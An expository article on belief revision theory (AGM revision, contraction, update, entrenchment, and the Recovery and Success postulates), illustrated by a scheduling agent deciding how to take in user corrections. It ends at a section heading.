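# Belief revision theory and human corrections of an AI agent

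## What a human correction asks an agent to change

Belief revision theory, a field shared by logic, philosophy and computer science, studies how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives a sentence that conflicts with them. The agent can be a person, a database or a program, and the sentence can come from a sensor, a book or a witness. A human correction is one such input, stating that one of the agent's beliefs is false, unsupported or out of date. In their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) count user corrections among the reasons AI systems need methods of belief revision.

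Accepting a correction looks like an easy case, since the human has already pointed out the mistake. Two questions make it harder. When should a newer statement override an older one, given that people misspeak and change their minds? And when should doubts about the source of a correction stop the agent from accepting it, even if the content is plausible enough? (A correction bears on what the agent believes and an instruction on what it does, so an agent can obey an order to clear Monday's calendar without believing that Monday's meeting has moved.)

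### Beliefs, worlds and ranks

Suppose an agent that keeps a team's calendar believes that the meeting is on Monday (m) and that the meeting's room is booked (b). A user then says, "It is not on Monday."

The agent's belief set, K, is the set of sentences it is committed to, closed under logical consequence, which means that any sentence that follows from K is already in K. Logicians write Cn(A) for all the consequences of a set A, so the scheduling agent has K = Cn({m, b}). That set contains m, b, "m and b", "m or the moon is made of cheese", and infinitely many other sentences. No real agent works them all out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this closure an unrealistic idealization and gives the philosopher Isaac Levi's reading, on which K contains what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the thought has ever occurred to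 it. That reading suits corrections rather well, because a user can fairly correct an agent on something it never said, provided that it follows from what the agent did say.

A possible world assigns true or false to every atomic sentence. Two atomic sentences give four worlds, and K corresponds to the worlds in which everything in K is true, which here is just one. The more an agent believes, the fewer worlds it leaves open. An agent with no opinion about the meeting or the room would leave all four open.

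K alone does not determine what the agent should fall back on when K turns out to be wrong. For that the theory uses a plausibility ordering, a ranking of worlds from most to least plausible, in which rank 0 holds the worlds that fit the agent's current beliefs. The scheduling agent has these ranks:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| m and b (Monday, room booked) | 0 |
| neither (not Monday, room not booked) | 1 |
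| m without b (Monday, room not booked) | 2 |
| b without m (not Monday, room booked) | 2 |

These ranks suit an agent that thinks that if it is wrong about either the meeting or the room booking, it is probably wrong about both. Another agent could hold exactly the same beliefs but put "b without m" at rank 1, and it would still believe in the booking after the same correction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a political example of such a pair, using belief bases. A belief base is a set of sentences that an agent believes independently of its other beliefs, and it is not closed under logical consequence. The agent derives its other beliefs from the base and gives them up when they lose their support. Abe's basic beliefs are that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob's are that the party will support the subsidy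 and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets on these matters are identical. When both learn that they were wrong about the party, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to. The scheduling agent resembles Bob.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

The dominant theory of belief change is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It has three operations on a belief set.

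Expansion, K+p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). This works as long as p is consistent with K. If the scheduling agent expanded by ¬m ("not m"), it would hold both m and ¬m. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent would be committed to every sentence in its language.

Contraction, K÷p, removes p without adding its negation. Deleting p alone is not enough, because other sentences in K may imply it and closure would then restore it. In terms of worlds, the agent keeps the worlds it already considered possible and adds the most plausible worlds in which p is false. When the scheduling agent contracts by m, it keeps "m and b" and adds "neither", which is at rank 1. It now has no view on whether the meeting is on Monday or whether the room is booked, but it still believes that either both are true or both are false.

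Revision, K\*p, adds p and removes whatever is needed to stay consistent. The agent keeps only the most plausible worlds in which p is true. Two worlds make ¬m true, "neither" at rank 1 and "b without m" at rank 2, so the agent keeps "neither". It now believes that the meeting is not on Monday and that the room is not booked, although the user never mentioned the room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Grove invented this construction in 1988 and proved that it matches the revisions that satisfy all the AGM postulates, the theory's rules for a single change.

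The Levi identity, K\*p = (K÷¬p)+p, connects the operations. Revising by a sentence is the same as contracting by its negation and then expanding by the sentence itself. In the example, contracting by m leaves the worlds "m and b" and "neither". Adding ¬m then rules out "m and b", so the agent arrives at the same single world as before.

### Three things a correction can call for

"You are wrong about that" does not settle which operation the agent should perform. Suppose the user says a little more.

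"You misread the invitation, it was never on Monday" means that the belief is false, and always was. The agent should revise by ¬m.

A person who says "That invitation was only a draft, nobody has picked a day" is telling the agent that its belief that the meeting is on Monday (m) lacks support. The meeting might still end up on Monday, so the agent should contract by m. If it revised by ¬m instead, it would start telling people that Monday is free, which nobody has told it.

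"I moved it this morning" means the belief was true but is now out of date. This calls for update, a change of belief because the world has changed. The agent starts from the world it took to be actual and works out what that world looks like after the change. Moving a meeting to another day does not, on its face, cancel a room, so the agent should end up with "b without m", a world that its plausibility ordering ranked last.

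| What the user means | Operation | Is the meeting on Monday? | Is the room booked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The belief was false | Revision by ¬m | No | No |
| The belief has no support | Contraction by m | No opinion | No opinion |
| The belief is out of date | Update by ¬m | No | Yes |

The last column shows the practical difference. After the revision there is no booking to deal with, after the update somebody ought to release the empty room, and after the contraction the agent should probably ask.

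Pure contraction may be rarer than the table suggests. In AGM, a contracted belief set is always a subset of the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people usually stop believing something because they have learned something else, which the new belief set should arguably contain. In one of its examples, a reader believes, on the strength of a book, that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and a knowledgeable friend then explains that the book is a historical novel. The reader stops believing that Cleopatra had children, without concluding that she had none, but now also believes that the book is a novel. Similarly, an agent that is told "that invitation was only a draft" should drop m and remember the remark, which it will need if somebody later cites the same invitation.

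### Revision against update

Revision and update are the pair most easily confused, because a user can ask for either in exactly the same words. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) distinguish them in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*. Revision takes in new information about a static world, while update brings a knowledge base up to date when the world it describes changes. Most database updates are of the second kind. Their example is "increase Joe's salary by 5%", which doesn't imply that the old salary was recorded incorrectly.

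Their best-known illustration involves a book and a magazine. Aravanis (2021) works through it in *Relevance in Belief Update*. An observer looks into a badly lit room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. That leaves two possible worlds, "book only" and "magazine only". The observer then tells a robot to put the book on the floor if it is on the table, and otherwise to do nothing. After the robot has finished, the new information is that the book is not on the table.

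Suppose the observer treats this as a revision. The new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, so every AGM revision operation reduces to expansion, which rules out "book only" and keeps "magazine only". The observer concludes that the magazine is on the table. But if the book was on the table, the magazine was already on the floor, and it is still there after the robot clears the book away.

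Update avoids this by treating each possible world separately. If only the book was on the table, the robot removed it and the table is now empty. If only the magazine was there, the robot did nothing and the magazine is still there. The observer should keep both outcomes as possibilities and have no opinion about whether the magazine is on the table. Formally, revision uses one plausibility ordering for the belief set as a whole. Update uses a separate ordering around each world the agent considers possible, finds the nearest worlds that fit the new sentence, and pools the results.

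In a second version of the story, nothing in the room moves, and a person standing by the table calls out, "the book isn't on the table." The inference to the magazine is now good. The observer has the same beliefs and receives the same sentence as before, but should reach a different conclusion, only because the sentence now describes a fact that held all along instead of an event.

Choosing update does not guarantee a sensible answer. Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates require that each world be closest to itself but put few limits on how the other worlds are ranked. Aravanis shows that some operations satisfy all of those postulates and still make the magazine jump onto the table, because they count "magazine only" as nearer to "book only" than the empty table is. The paper therefore adds a relevance condition, which requires that changing a world to fit a new sentence leave alone the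 parts that the sentence does not concern. The scheduling agent relied on the same condition when it kept the room booked after the meeting moved. If the office's software releases a room whenever its meeting moves, the agent also needs to know that, and it cannot learn it from a general rule of update.

In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II*, Friedman and Halpern (1999) find the contrast between static and changing worlds somewhat misleading. They argue that revision requires only that the propositions be static. "At time 0 the block is on the table" stays true or false whatever happens later, while "the block is on the table" tacitly refers to the present moment. This distinction seems to explain the difficulty with corrections better than the contrast between worlds does. If a user says "It is not on Monday", the agent cannot tell from the words alone whether the user is disputing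 what it believed yesterday or reporting what has happened since, because the sentence is undated. Dating the sentences would remove much of the ambiguity.

Revision and updating also differ in the trust they require. *Dynamics of Beliefs* describes revision as a way to improve beliefs by taking in "more reliable pieces of evidence". An agent that revises in this sense has already decided that the user is more reliable than whatever led it to m. An agent that updates need not think its earlier source was less reliable than the user, since each could have been right at the time.

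### Where the theory came from

Belief revision theory comes partly from computer science. In 1979 Jon Doyle described truth maintenance systems, programs that record each belief and the reasons for it. When a reason fails, the program can find the conclusions that depended on it and stop treating them as believed, unless another recorded argument supports them. In 1983 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi introduced priorities among the sentences in a database. In philosophy, Levi posed many of the field's problems during the 1970s and built much of its formal framework.

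Belief revision theory also grew partly out of a question about law. Carnota and Rodríguez (2006), in *Carlos Alchourrón y la inteligencia artificial*, trace this to a lecture that Makinson gave in Argentina in the late 1960s. Alchourrón, a legal philosopher in Buenos Aires, attended and soon raised a puzzle about repealing a norm. If the norm follows from others in the code, the legislature must repeal some of those too, and there are often several ways to do so. Makinson first responded that "logic cannot adjudicate between the different possibilities". He was right, but the two came to think that logic could still provide principles for every repeal to satisfy, and they published a first attempt in 1981. They soon noticed that the same problem arises for sentences that aren't laws. For example, it arises when a user denies something that an agent inferred from two premises but doesn't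 say which premise is wrong.

Gärdenfors, who had come to belief change from the study of conditional sentences, was meanwhile writing postulates for the same operations. Alchourrón and Makinson sent their next paper to the journal *Theoria* partly because he edited it. That paper examined two ways to contract, both of which start from the largest subsets of a belief set that no longer imply the unwanted sentence. The first keeps only what all of these subsets share, which is too little, because an agent that revises this way after hearing something that contradicts its beliefs retains only the new sentence and its consequences. The second keeps a single subset, which leaves the agent after such a revision with an opinion on every question its language can express. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) instead selected some of the subsets and kept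 what those had in common. They proved that contractions built in this way are exactly those that satisfy Gärdenfors's basic postulates. Gärdenfors had wanted to start from revision, but the other two preferred contraction and, as Makinson later recalled, more or less outvoted him.

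## The AGM rules for a single correction

When a user tells the scheduling agent that the meeting is not on Monday, the eight AGM postulates limit what the agent may believe afterwards, but they allow more than one result. Six basic postulates cover the response to one input, and two supplementary postulates connect the responses to different inputs.

| Postulate | In symbols | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
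| Closure | K\*p = Cn(K\*p) | The new beliefs include everything that follows from them. |
| Success | p ∈ K\*p | The agent believes the input. |
| Inclusion | K\*p ⊆ K+p | The agent believes nothing beyond its old beliefs, the input and their joint consequences. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K\*p = K+p | If the input does not conflict with the old beliefs, the agent simply adds it. |
| Consistency | K\*p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory input can make the agent inconsistent. |
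| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K\*p = K\*q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K\*(p ∧ q) ⊆ (K\*p)+q | Revising by "p and q" gives nothing beyond what revising by p and then adding q would give. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K\*p, then (K\*p)+q ⊆ K\*(p ∧ q) | If q fits with the result of revising by p, revising by "p and q" gives at least as much. |

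Success is the most controversial of the basic six, because it gives the agent no way to turn a correction down.

Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, in *General Belief Revision*, read Inclusion, Vacuity and the two supplementary postulates as requiring that a revision remove as little from K as consistency allows. Inclusion and Vacuity don't require this when a correction contradicts what the agent believes. The scheduling agent believes m, so Vacuity does not apply to the input ¬m. Inclusion does apply, but K+¬m is inconsistent and contains every sentence, so any result is a subset of it. For an input that contradicts the agent's beliefs, the basic postulates require only that the agent believe the input, stay consistent, accept the consequences of its beliefs and ignore differences of wording.

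Together, the supplementary postulates also require that if q is consistent with what the agent would believe after revising by p, then revising by "p and q" has the same result as revising by p and then adding q. Suppose the agent has no idea who is chairing the meeting. If it is told "It is not on Monday, and Ana is chairing", it should end up with the same beliefs as if it had revised by "It is not on Monday" and then added that Ana is chairing.

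An agent can obey all six basic postulates and still respond erratically. Suppose that when it hears "You can't be right about both the day and the room", it concludes that the meeting is not on Monday and that the room is booked. When it hears "It is not on Monday" instead, it concludes that the room is not booked. Superexpansion rules this out. "Not on Monday" is logically equivalent to "not both, and not on Monday", so after hearing it, the agent can believe only what follows from adding "not on Monday" to the beliefs it would hold after hearing "not both". Those beliefs include that the room is booked, so the agent cannot conclude that it is not.

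Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, presents the supplementary postulates as generalizations of Inclusion and Vacuity, which they reduce to when p is a tautology. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, omits them, finding no strong intuitive reason for them, but the example of the erratic agent seems a fairly good reason to include them.

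### Revision by way of contraction

The postulates describe acceptable results, and partial meet contraction, the construction in the 1985 paper, is a way to produce one. To revise K by ¬m, an agent can use the Levi identity, K\*p = (K÷¬p)+p, which means contracting by m and then adding ¬m. It has to contract first because adding ¬m directly to K would produce a contradiction.

The contraction starts from the largest subsets of K that do not imply m, called remainders. With two atomic sentences, there are exactly two remainders. Cn({b}) keeps the room booking, and Cn({m ↔ b}), where ↔ means "if and only if", keeps the link between the day and the room. The agent cannot keep both the booking and the link, because together they imply m.

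A selection function picks one or both, and the agent keeps what the selected remainders have in common before it adds ¬m.

| Selected | K÷m | After adding ¬m |
|---|---|---|
| Cn({b}) | Cn({b}) | Not Monday, room booked |
| Cn({m ↔ b}) | Cn({m ↔ b}) | Not Monday, room not booked |
| Both | Cn({m → b}) | Not Monday, no opinion about the room |

Each row belongs to some revision operation that satisfies all eight postulates. The supplementary postulates also require the agent's selections to follow an order. Alchourrón and colleagues proved a second theorem, which is roughly that a partial meet contraction satisfies the supplementary postulates for contraction when the agent always selects the best remainders according to one transitive preference. The Levi identity extends this result to revision. The erratic agent has no single transitive preference that guides its selections.

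### Revision by plausible worlds

The possible-worlds construction puts the preference on worlds instead of remainders. It fits into one line:

K\*p = th(min([p], ≤))

Here [p] is the set of worlds where p is true, min selects the most plausible of them according to the ordering ≤, and th collects the sentences that are true in all the selected worlds. The ordering must be faithful to K, which means that it is transitive, compares every pair of worlds, and places exactly the worlds that fit K at rank 0.

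Grove pictured the ordering as a set of concentric spheres around the worlds that fit K. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where p is true and keeps only the worlds in that sphere where p is true. Katsuno and Mendelzon restated the construction in 1991 as a ranking of finitely many worlds, which is the form the scheduling example uses.

By the representation theorem, a revision satisfies all eight postulates if and only if some faithful ordering produces it, even if the agent's designer never thought of one. For any two worlds that conflict with K, revising by the sentence that is true in only those two shows how they are ordered. The world that survives is the more plausible one, and if both survive, they are tied. For "neither" and "b without m", that sentence is ¬m. So a user who says "It is not on Monday" and then asks about the room learns which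 of those two worlds the agent considers more plausible.

This method needs a language that can express "one or the other". In *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) extend the theorem to every logic with a classical notion of truth in a world, but for some of these logics they have to drop the requirement that preferences between worlds be transitive. In Horn logic, which is limited to rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", an agent could satisfy the postulates while preferring world A to B, B to C, and C to A. Falakh and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in any logic that allows "or" between sentences.

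The theorem guarantees that an ordering exists, but not that it is a good guide to meetings and rooms.

### What happens to the room

The scheduling agent stopped believing that the room was booked because of how it ranks the worlds, and the postulates do not require that ranking. Three worlds conflict with K, and there are thirteen ways to rank them if ties are allowed, all of which satisfy the postulates. After "It is not on Monday", five of these rankings leave the agent believing that the room is not booked, five leave it believing that the room is still booked, and three leave it with no opinion.

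Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision*, use the same case, with a and b for the two beliefs, as evidence that the postulates are too permissive. They argue that a correction about a should leave b alone because b is irrelevant to a. Whether this criticism applies to the scheduling agent depends on where its beliefs came from. If it read the day and the room in the same email, a mistake about the day is some reason to doubt the room. If it got the room from the building's booking system, it has no such reason, and its ranks are bad.

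The same ranks give a more dubious result when the user says, "Either the day or the room is wrong." The most plausible world where that is true is "neither", so the agent concludes that both are wrong, although the user claimed only that at least one was. Parikh gives a similar example. Someone believes that the country Saturnia is hot and the country Urania is cold, and then learns that their climates are very similar. They must give up one of these beliefs, but the postulates don't determine which.

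### Entrenchment

An agent can choose which beliefs to give up by comparing how entrenched they are. Gärdenfors proposed that it should give up those with the least explanatory power and informational value. It would then usually keep beliefs in natural laws over beliefs in single facts. This is sensible for a physicist, but when a human corrects a scheduling agent, the mistaken belief may be a general rule such as "the team always meets on Mondays".

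Formally, entrenchment is a transitive ordering of sentences. A sentence is never more entrenched than its consequences, since the agent cannot give up a consequence and keep the sentence that implies it. For the same reason, a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Sentences outside K are the least entrenched, and only tautologies are the most entrenched.

The ordering of worlds determines the ordering of sentences. A belief is as entrenched as the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false. For the scheduling agent this gives the following values, where ∨ means "or":

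| Belief | Most plausible world where it is false | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| m | neither | 1 |
| b | neither | 1 |
| m ∨ b | neither | 1 |
| b → m | b without m | 2 |
| m ↔ b | m without b, or b without m | 2 |

The agent holds the link between the day and the room more firmly than it holds either belief. This is equivalent to ranking "neither" below the other two worlds, but is perhaps easier to check with the person who built the agent.

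For any consistent input p, Aravanis and colleagues give the rule that K\*p contains q exactly when ¬p is less entrenched than ¬p ∨ q. With ¬m as the input, the revised set keeps b only if m is less entrenched than m ∨ b. Both are at 1, so the revision removes b. It adds ¬b because m ∨ ¬b is equivalent to b → m, which is at 2 and so more entrenched than m.

A belief that is more entrenched than the one the user corrects always survives, and a less entrenched belief may survive too. If the agent had ranked "m without b" at 1, "b without m" at 2 and "neither" at 3, it would have held b less firmly than m but still kept b after losing m. Entrenchment doesn't protect the corrected belief itself, because the Success postulate requires the agent to accept ¬m however firmly it held m.

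### Belief bases

A belief base can also determine which other beliefs an agent should give up after a correction, as it did for Abe and Bob, who held the same beliefs on different bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of belief sets can also handle their case by giving each of them a different selection mechanism. With a base, the difference is in the stored sentences, where someone can inspect it.

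Partial meet contraction works on bases just as it does on belief sets. The scheduling agent's belief set could come from any of these three:

| Base | After contraction by m | After adding ¬m |
|---|---|---|
| {m, b} | {b} | Not Monday, room booked |
| {m, m ↔ b} | {m ↔ b} | Not Monday, room not booked |
| {m ∧ b} | Empty | Not Monday, no opinion about the room |

Abe's base resembles {m, b} and Bob's resembles {m, m ↔ b}. The base {m ∧ b} suits an agent that saved a whole email as one sentence and so must keep or drop all of it. These bases give the same three results that the selection function allowed, but the result now depends on how the agent wrote down its beliefs. An agent that saves separate notes about the day and the room will keep the booking, while one that puts both in a single note will lose it. Designers of an agent's memory choose between these formats even if they aren't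 thinking about corrections.

With a base, the agent can also revise in the reverse order, adding ¬m first and then restoring consistency. There is only one inconsistent belief set but many inconsistent bases, so an agent that briefly holds both m and ¬m can still tell which sentences conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this method external revision, which has different logical properties from revision in the Levi order.

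### The Recovery postulate

Contraction has postulates of its own, and Recovery is the most disputed:

K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

If the agent stops believing p and then adds p back, all its old beliefs return. This fits some cases well. A person who believes there is a dollar in her pocket, loses that belief and then regains it seems to end up with the same beliefs she started with.

The Cleopatra example shows the problem with Recovery. The reader of the historical novel has stopped believing that Cleopatra had a child, and then learns from a reliable source that she did. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for that was the novel. This happens because AGM contraction adds only worlds in which Cleopatra had no children. In every world the reader now considers possible, she had either no children or both a son and a daughter,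 and learning that she had a child rules out the worlds with none.

Another of the encyclopedia's examples has a worse result. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. After receiving new information, they withdraw the belief that he is a criminal, and so also the belief that he is a mass murderer. They then learn that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so by Recovery they must again believe that he is a mass murderer.

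This affects a correction that takes away the support for a belief. When a user says that the invitation was only a draft, the scheduling agent contracts by m but still believes that either both things are true or neither is. If somebody later says "Monday it is, then", the agent will believe that the room is booked, though nobody has mentioned the room since the draft. The problem does not arise when a user says that a belief is false, because once the agent adds ¬m, the leftover sentence "if Monday, then booked" no longer supports anything. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, set out the theorem behind this, which is that a contraction satisfying all the basic postulates except Recovery still yields, through the Levi identity, a revision that satisfies all six basic revision postulates.

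Defenders of Recovery reply that the examples misdescribe what the agent gives up. *Recovery Recovered* (2000) argues that the conflict with intuition disappears once one identifies the contracted beliefs more carefully. On that view, the reader who learns that the book is a novel presumably withdraws not only "Cleopatra had a child" but also the conditional that would restore the beliefs about a son and a daughter. A reviewer of *Recovery Recovered* attributes the dispute to AGM's use of logically closed sets of sentences, which don't record how the agent came to believe them.

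Recovery is hard to avoid. For belief sets, it is implied even by core-retainment, an apparently weaker rule that lets the agent give up a belief only if that belief contributes in some way to the fact that K implies p. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco investigated severe withdrawal, a contraction that avoids Recovery but links unrelated beliefs. If a scholar believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then under severe withdrawal either giving up the belief about the car makes her lose the one about Shakespeare, or giving up the belief about Shakespeare makes her lose the one about the car.

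Recovery fails for belief bases, which is desirable in this example. If the reader's base holds "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", contraction removes both, and the later news adds only that she had a child. But the failure is a problem when a user takes back a correction. An agent with the base {m, b} that hears "It is not on Monday" ends up with {¬m, b}. If the user then says "Sorry, ignore that, I was looking at the wrong week", contracting by ¬m leaves {b} without restoring m. *Base Belief Change* addresses this problem by showing how existing operations can restore retracted base beliefs more often while still requiring support for derived beliefs.

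### Relevance

The weakest point of the eight postulates is how much they allow an agent to forget. An agent satisfies all eight if it adds any input consistent with its beliefs but responds to a contradictory input by keeping only that input and its consequences. If this agent believes the meeting is on Monday and is told that it isn't, it forgets the room, the names of the team and its own time zone. Its ordering has just two ranks, with the worlds that fit K at 0 and all the others at 1, so any correction that contradicts K leaves every world that fits the correction equally plausible.

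Parikh's remedy is an axiom that keeps a correction on one subject from changing beliefs about unrelated subjects. He writes that he has beliefs about where his children are, the health of his teeth and a coming election in India. If he turns out to be wrong about the children, his beliefs about the election should not change. Formally, a belief set K splits if K = Cn({x, y}) for sentences x and y that share no atomic sentences. Axiom (P) requires that an input expressed in the vocabulary of x change only the part of K that comes from x, so the agent revises Cn({x}) on its own and adds y back unchanged.

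The axiom rules out the agent that forgets everything. Parikh proved it consistent with the six basic postulates, and later work, summarized by Aravanis and colleagues, showed it consistent with all eight. In *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*, Kourousias and Makinson (2007) extended the result that every belief set has one finest splitting to infinite languages, so there is a definite answer to which beliefs count as separate. However, in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) proved that the axiom conflicts with the most influential postulates for repeated revision.

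Axiom (P) also rules out the scheduling agent. Its belief set, Cn({m, b}), splits into a part about the day and a part about the room, so a correction about the day must leave the booking in place. This seems too strict if the agent has good reason to link the two. Parikh answers that we can choose which sentences to treat as atomic. In his example, two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a movie together. Parikh believes that they are together and that Uma is not home. When he finds that Uma is home, he should keep "they are together" and conclude that Vikram is home too. To get this result, he treats "Vikram is home if and only if Uma is" as an atomic sentence in place of "Vikram is home".

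The scheduling agent could do the same with m ↔ b. Its belief set would then split into the day and the link, and under axiom (P) it would have to drop the booking. The axiom protects unrelated beliefs, but somebody still has to choose the vocabulary, and that choice determines which beliefs count as related.

### Reasons for beliefs

Pollock and Gillies argue that a theory of revision has to consider the arguments that support an agent's beliefs, and that AGM's starting point, a set of sentences with logical relations between them, leaves those arguments out. If a worked-out theory of reasons conflicts with the AGM postulates, they write, "so much the worse for the postulates". Camargo, by contrast, treats the postulates as an account of rational revision, so a counterexample from real life only shows somebody revising irrationally. Taken strictly, that view would make it hard for any example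 to count against the postulates.

Pollock and Gillies's objection centers on the undercutting defeater, which is a reason to distrust an inference but not to reject its conclusion. For example, an observer infers that an object is red because it looks red, then learns that red lights are shining on it. Red objects also look red under red light, so this is no evidence that the object is some other color, but it removes the observer's grounds for believing that it is red.

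The remark "That invitation was only a draft" works the same way. Call it d, and suppose the agent had no earlier view about whether the invitation was a draft. Then d is consistent with K, so Vacuity requires the agent to add d and keep all its other beliefs, including that the meeting is on Monday. The agent gets the right result only if something outside the theory recognizes that the remark calls for contraction by m.

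They also argue that K\*p is not well defined, because what an agent should believe after learning p depends on how it learned p. If the meeting is not on Monday because the invitation was meant for another team, the room booking is probably the other team's too, but if the organizer typed the wrong day, the booking may be fine. The user could say "It is not on Monday" in either case. A defender of AGM can answer that the explanation belongs in the input, and that revising by "not Monday, the organizer mistyped it" is a different revision. This answer works when the user gives the explanation in words, but it does not cover differences in how strongly the agent's evidence supports its beliefs.

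Pollock and Gillies replace the belief set with an inference graph, which records every conclusion the agent has drawn, what the agent drew it from, and which conclusions defeat which others. The input is an argument instead of a sentence. The agent adds the argument to the graph and recomputes which conclusions stand. Pollock implemented the underlying theory in a program called OSCAR. The graph has to include defeated conclusions because they can still affect whether other conclusions stand. If Smith and Jones are equally reliable and each calls the other a liar, the agent should not believe either accusation. But if Smith then says that it is raining, the unresolved accusation against Smith is enough to stop the agent from believing the report.

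Belief bases can meet part of this objection. Suppose the agent's base contains "the invitation says Monday", "the invitation is not a draft" and "if the invitation says Monday and is not a draft, the meeting is on Monday". The agent then holds m only because it follows from these sentences. When the user says that the invitation was a draft, the agent removes the second sentence and adds the user's remark. Nothing in the base supports m any longer, so the agent drops it without concluding that the meeting is on some other day. Ordinary base revision alone therefore gives the result Pollock and Gillies want.

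It works, though, only for assumptions the agent has written down. An invitation could also be forged, meant as a joke or left over from last year, and the base needs a separate sentence for each possibility. OSCAR also requires somebody to specify what would defeat each kind of inference, but it can apply one specification to every invitation the agent reads.

A base also doesn't record how strong a reason is. In one of Pollock and Gillies's examples, a person in a windowless room hears from Jones that it is raining, and then hears from Smith, whom the person trusts as much as Jones, that it is not. Pollock and Gillies hold that the person should have no opinion about the rain. An agent that follows Success and revises its base by each report in turn will believe Smith only because Smith spoke last.

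## Must every correction be believed? The success postulate

The Success postulate, p ∈ K\*p, requires an agent to believe any sentence by which it revises its beliefs. If human corrections go straight into the revision operation, the agent believes all of them, just as it believed Smith about the rain. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern note that Hans Rott counted Success among the postulates "beyond controversy", and then dispute it.

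There is a respectable argument for believing every correction:

1. The correction is evidence that the agent lacked when it formed its belief.
2. It concerns the same situation as that belief.
3. It is more reliable than whatever it contradicts.
4. So the agent should believe it.

Many corrections fit this description. For example, the person who organized a meeting usually knows which day it is on, while the scheduling agent has only read an email. In each of the five harder cases below, the meeting is on Monday, the agent believes that it is, and a message from the user's account reads "It is not on Monday."

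| What happened | New evidence? | Same situation? | More reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: the user meant to type "It is now on Monday" | No | Yes | No |
| Joke: the meeting has moved four times and the user is being sarcastic | No | Yes | No |
| Misinformed user: the user is looking at next week's calendar | Only about next week | No | No |
| Impostor: somebody who wants the room is using the user's account | No | Yes | No |
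| Honest error: the organizer, who is usually right, misremembers | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a rule |

It is easy to mistake a new message for new evidence. If a user quotes an email that the agent has already read, the message adds no evidence. *A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) covers theories in which new information gets no special priority "due to its novelty".

The premise that the user and the agent are describing the same situation affects how the agent should take in a correction more than whether it should accept one. If the user is thinking of the wrong week, the premise is false and the agent should keep its belief. The premise is also false if the user moved the meeting this morning, but in that case the agent should believe the user and update.

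The argument therefore depends mostly on reliability. When the organizer misremembers, all three premises hold and the agent still ends up with a false belief. This is a weak objection, because an agent that rejected this correction would have to reject many true ones on the same grounds. The slip, the joke, the wrong week and the impostor are real objections, since in those cases the agent gives up a true belief for no good reason. An agent that feeds the content of each message into AGM revision cannot treat these cases differently, because K\*p depends only on K and p, and p is the same sentence in every row of the table.

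### Contradictory and incredible corrections

People sometimes contradict themselves within a single message. Suppose a user writes, "The meeting is on Monday whenever Ana chairs, Ana is chairing this one, and it is not on Monday." If the agent treats the message as one input, Success requires it to believe all three parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the agent must then believe every other sentence in its language too. The Consistency postulate doesn't prevent this, because it covers only consistent inputs.

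The next consistent correction would make the agent consistent again. But there is only one inconsistent belief set, so it doesn't show what the agent believed before the message. If the user had sent the three sentences separately, the agent would have believed the last one and given up one of the other two, which is far less damaging.

Friedman and Halpern ask in what sense anyone could learn a contradiction. Exempting contradictions from the success postulate would be a small repair. The encyclopedia describes a probabilistic model that agrees with AGM revision on every consistent input and leaves the belief set unchanged when the input is contradictory.

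Corrections that are not credible are harder to deal with. "The meeting is on 30 February" is logically consistent, since logic alone doesn't determine how long February is. The success postulate requires the agent to believe it, and therefore to give up its belief that February never has thirty days, however entrenched that belief is. This could then introduce errors into the agent's beliefs about every other appointment in late February.

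According to the encyclopedia, it is plausible that an agent should consider some statements so unlikely that nothing could make it believe them. Friedman and Halpern similarly object that Success rules out beliefs so firm that the agent could never accept their negations.

### Success as a rule for vetted inputs

Gärdenfors's own account of revision avoids these objections. As Friedman and Halpern describe it, K consists of the sentences the agent accepts, or treats as true, and the agent revises by p only after accepting p. The scheduling agent would read "It is not on Monday", consider who sent it and whether the sender was serious, and then either accept it or not. It would revise only if it accepted the message. On this reading, Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern write in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, Success holds "almost by definition".

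This is a good defense. If the agent vets its inputs properly, the joke, the impostor's message and the 30 February date never reach the revision operation. A theory of how to add a sentence to a set of beliefs does not also have to explain when to believe the sentence, just as a proof system is not at fault for false axioms. Engineers can also improve the check on senders without changing the code that revises beliefs. *Revising the AGM Postulates* (Fermé, 1999) lists this approach among the ways to build a revision operation, under the name "decision + revision".

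### The filter that nobody has described

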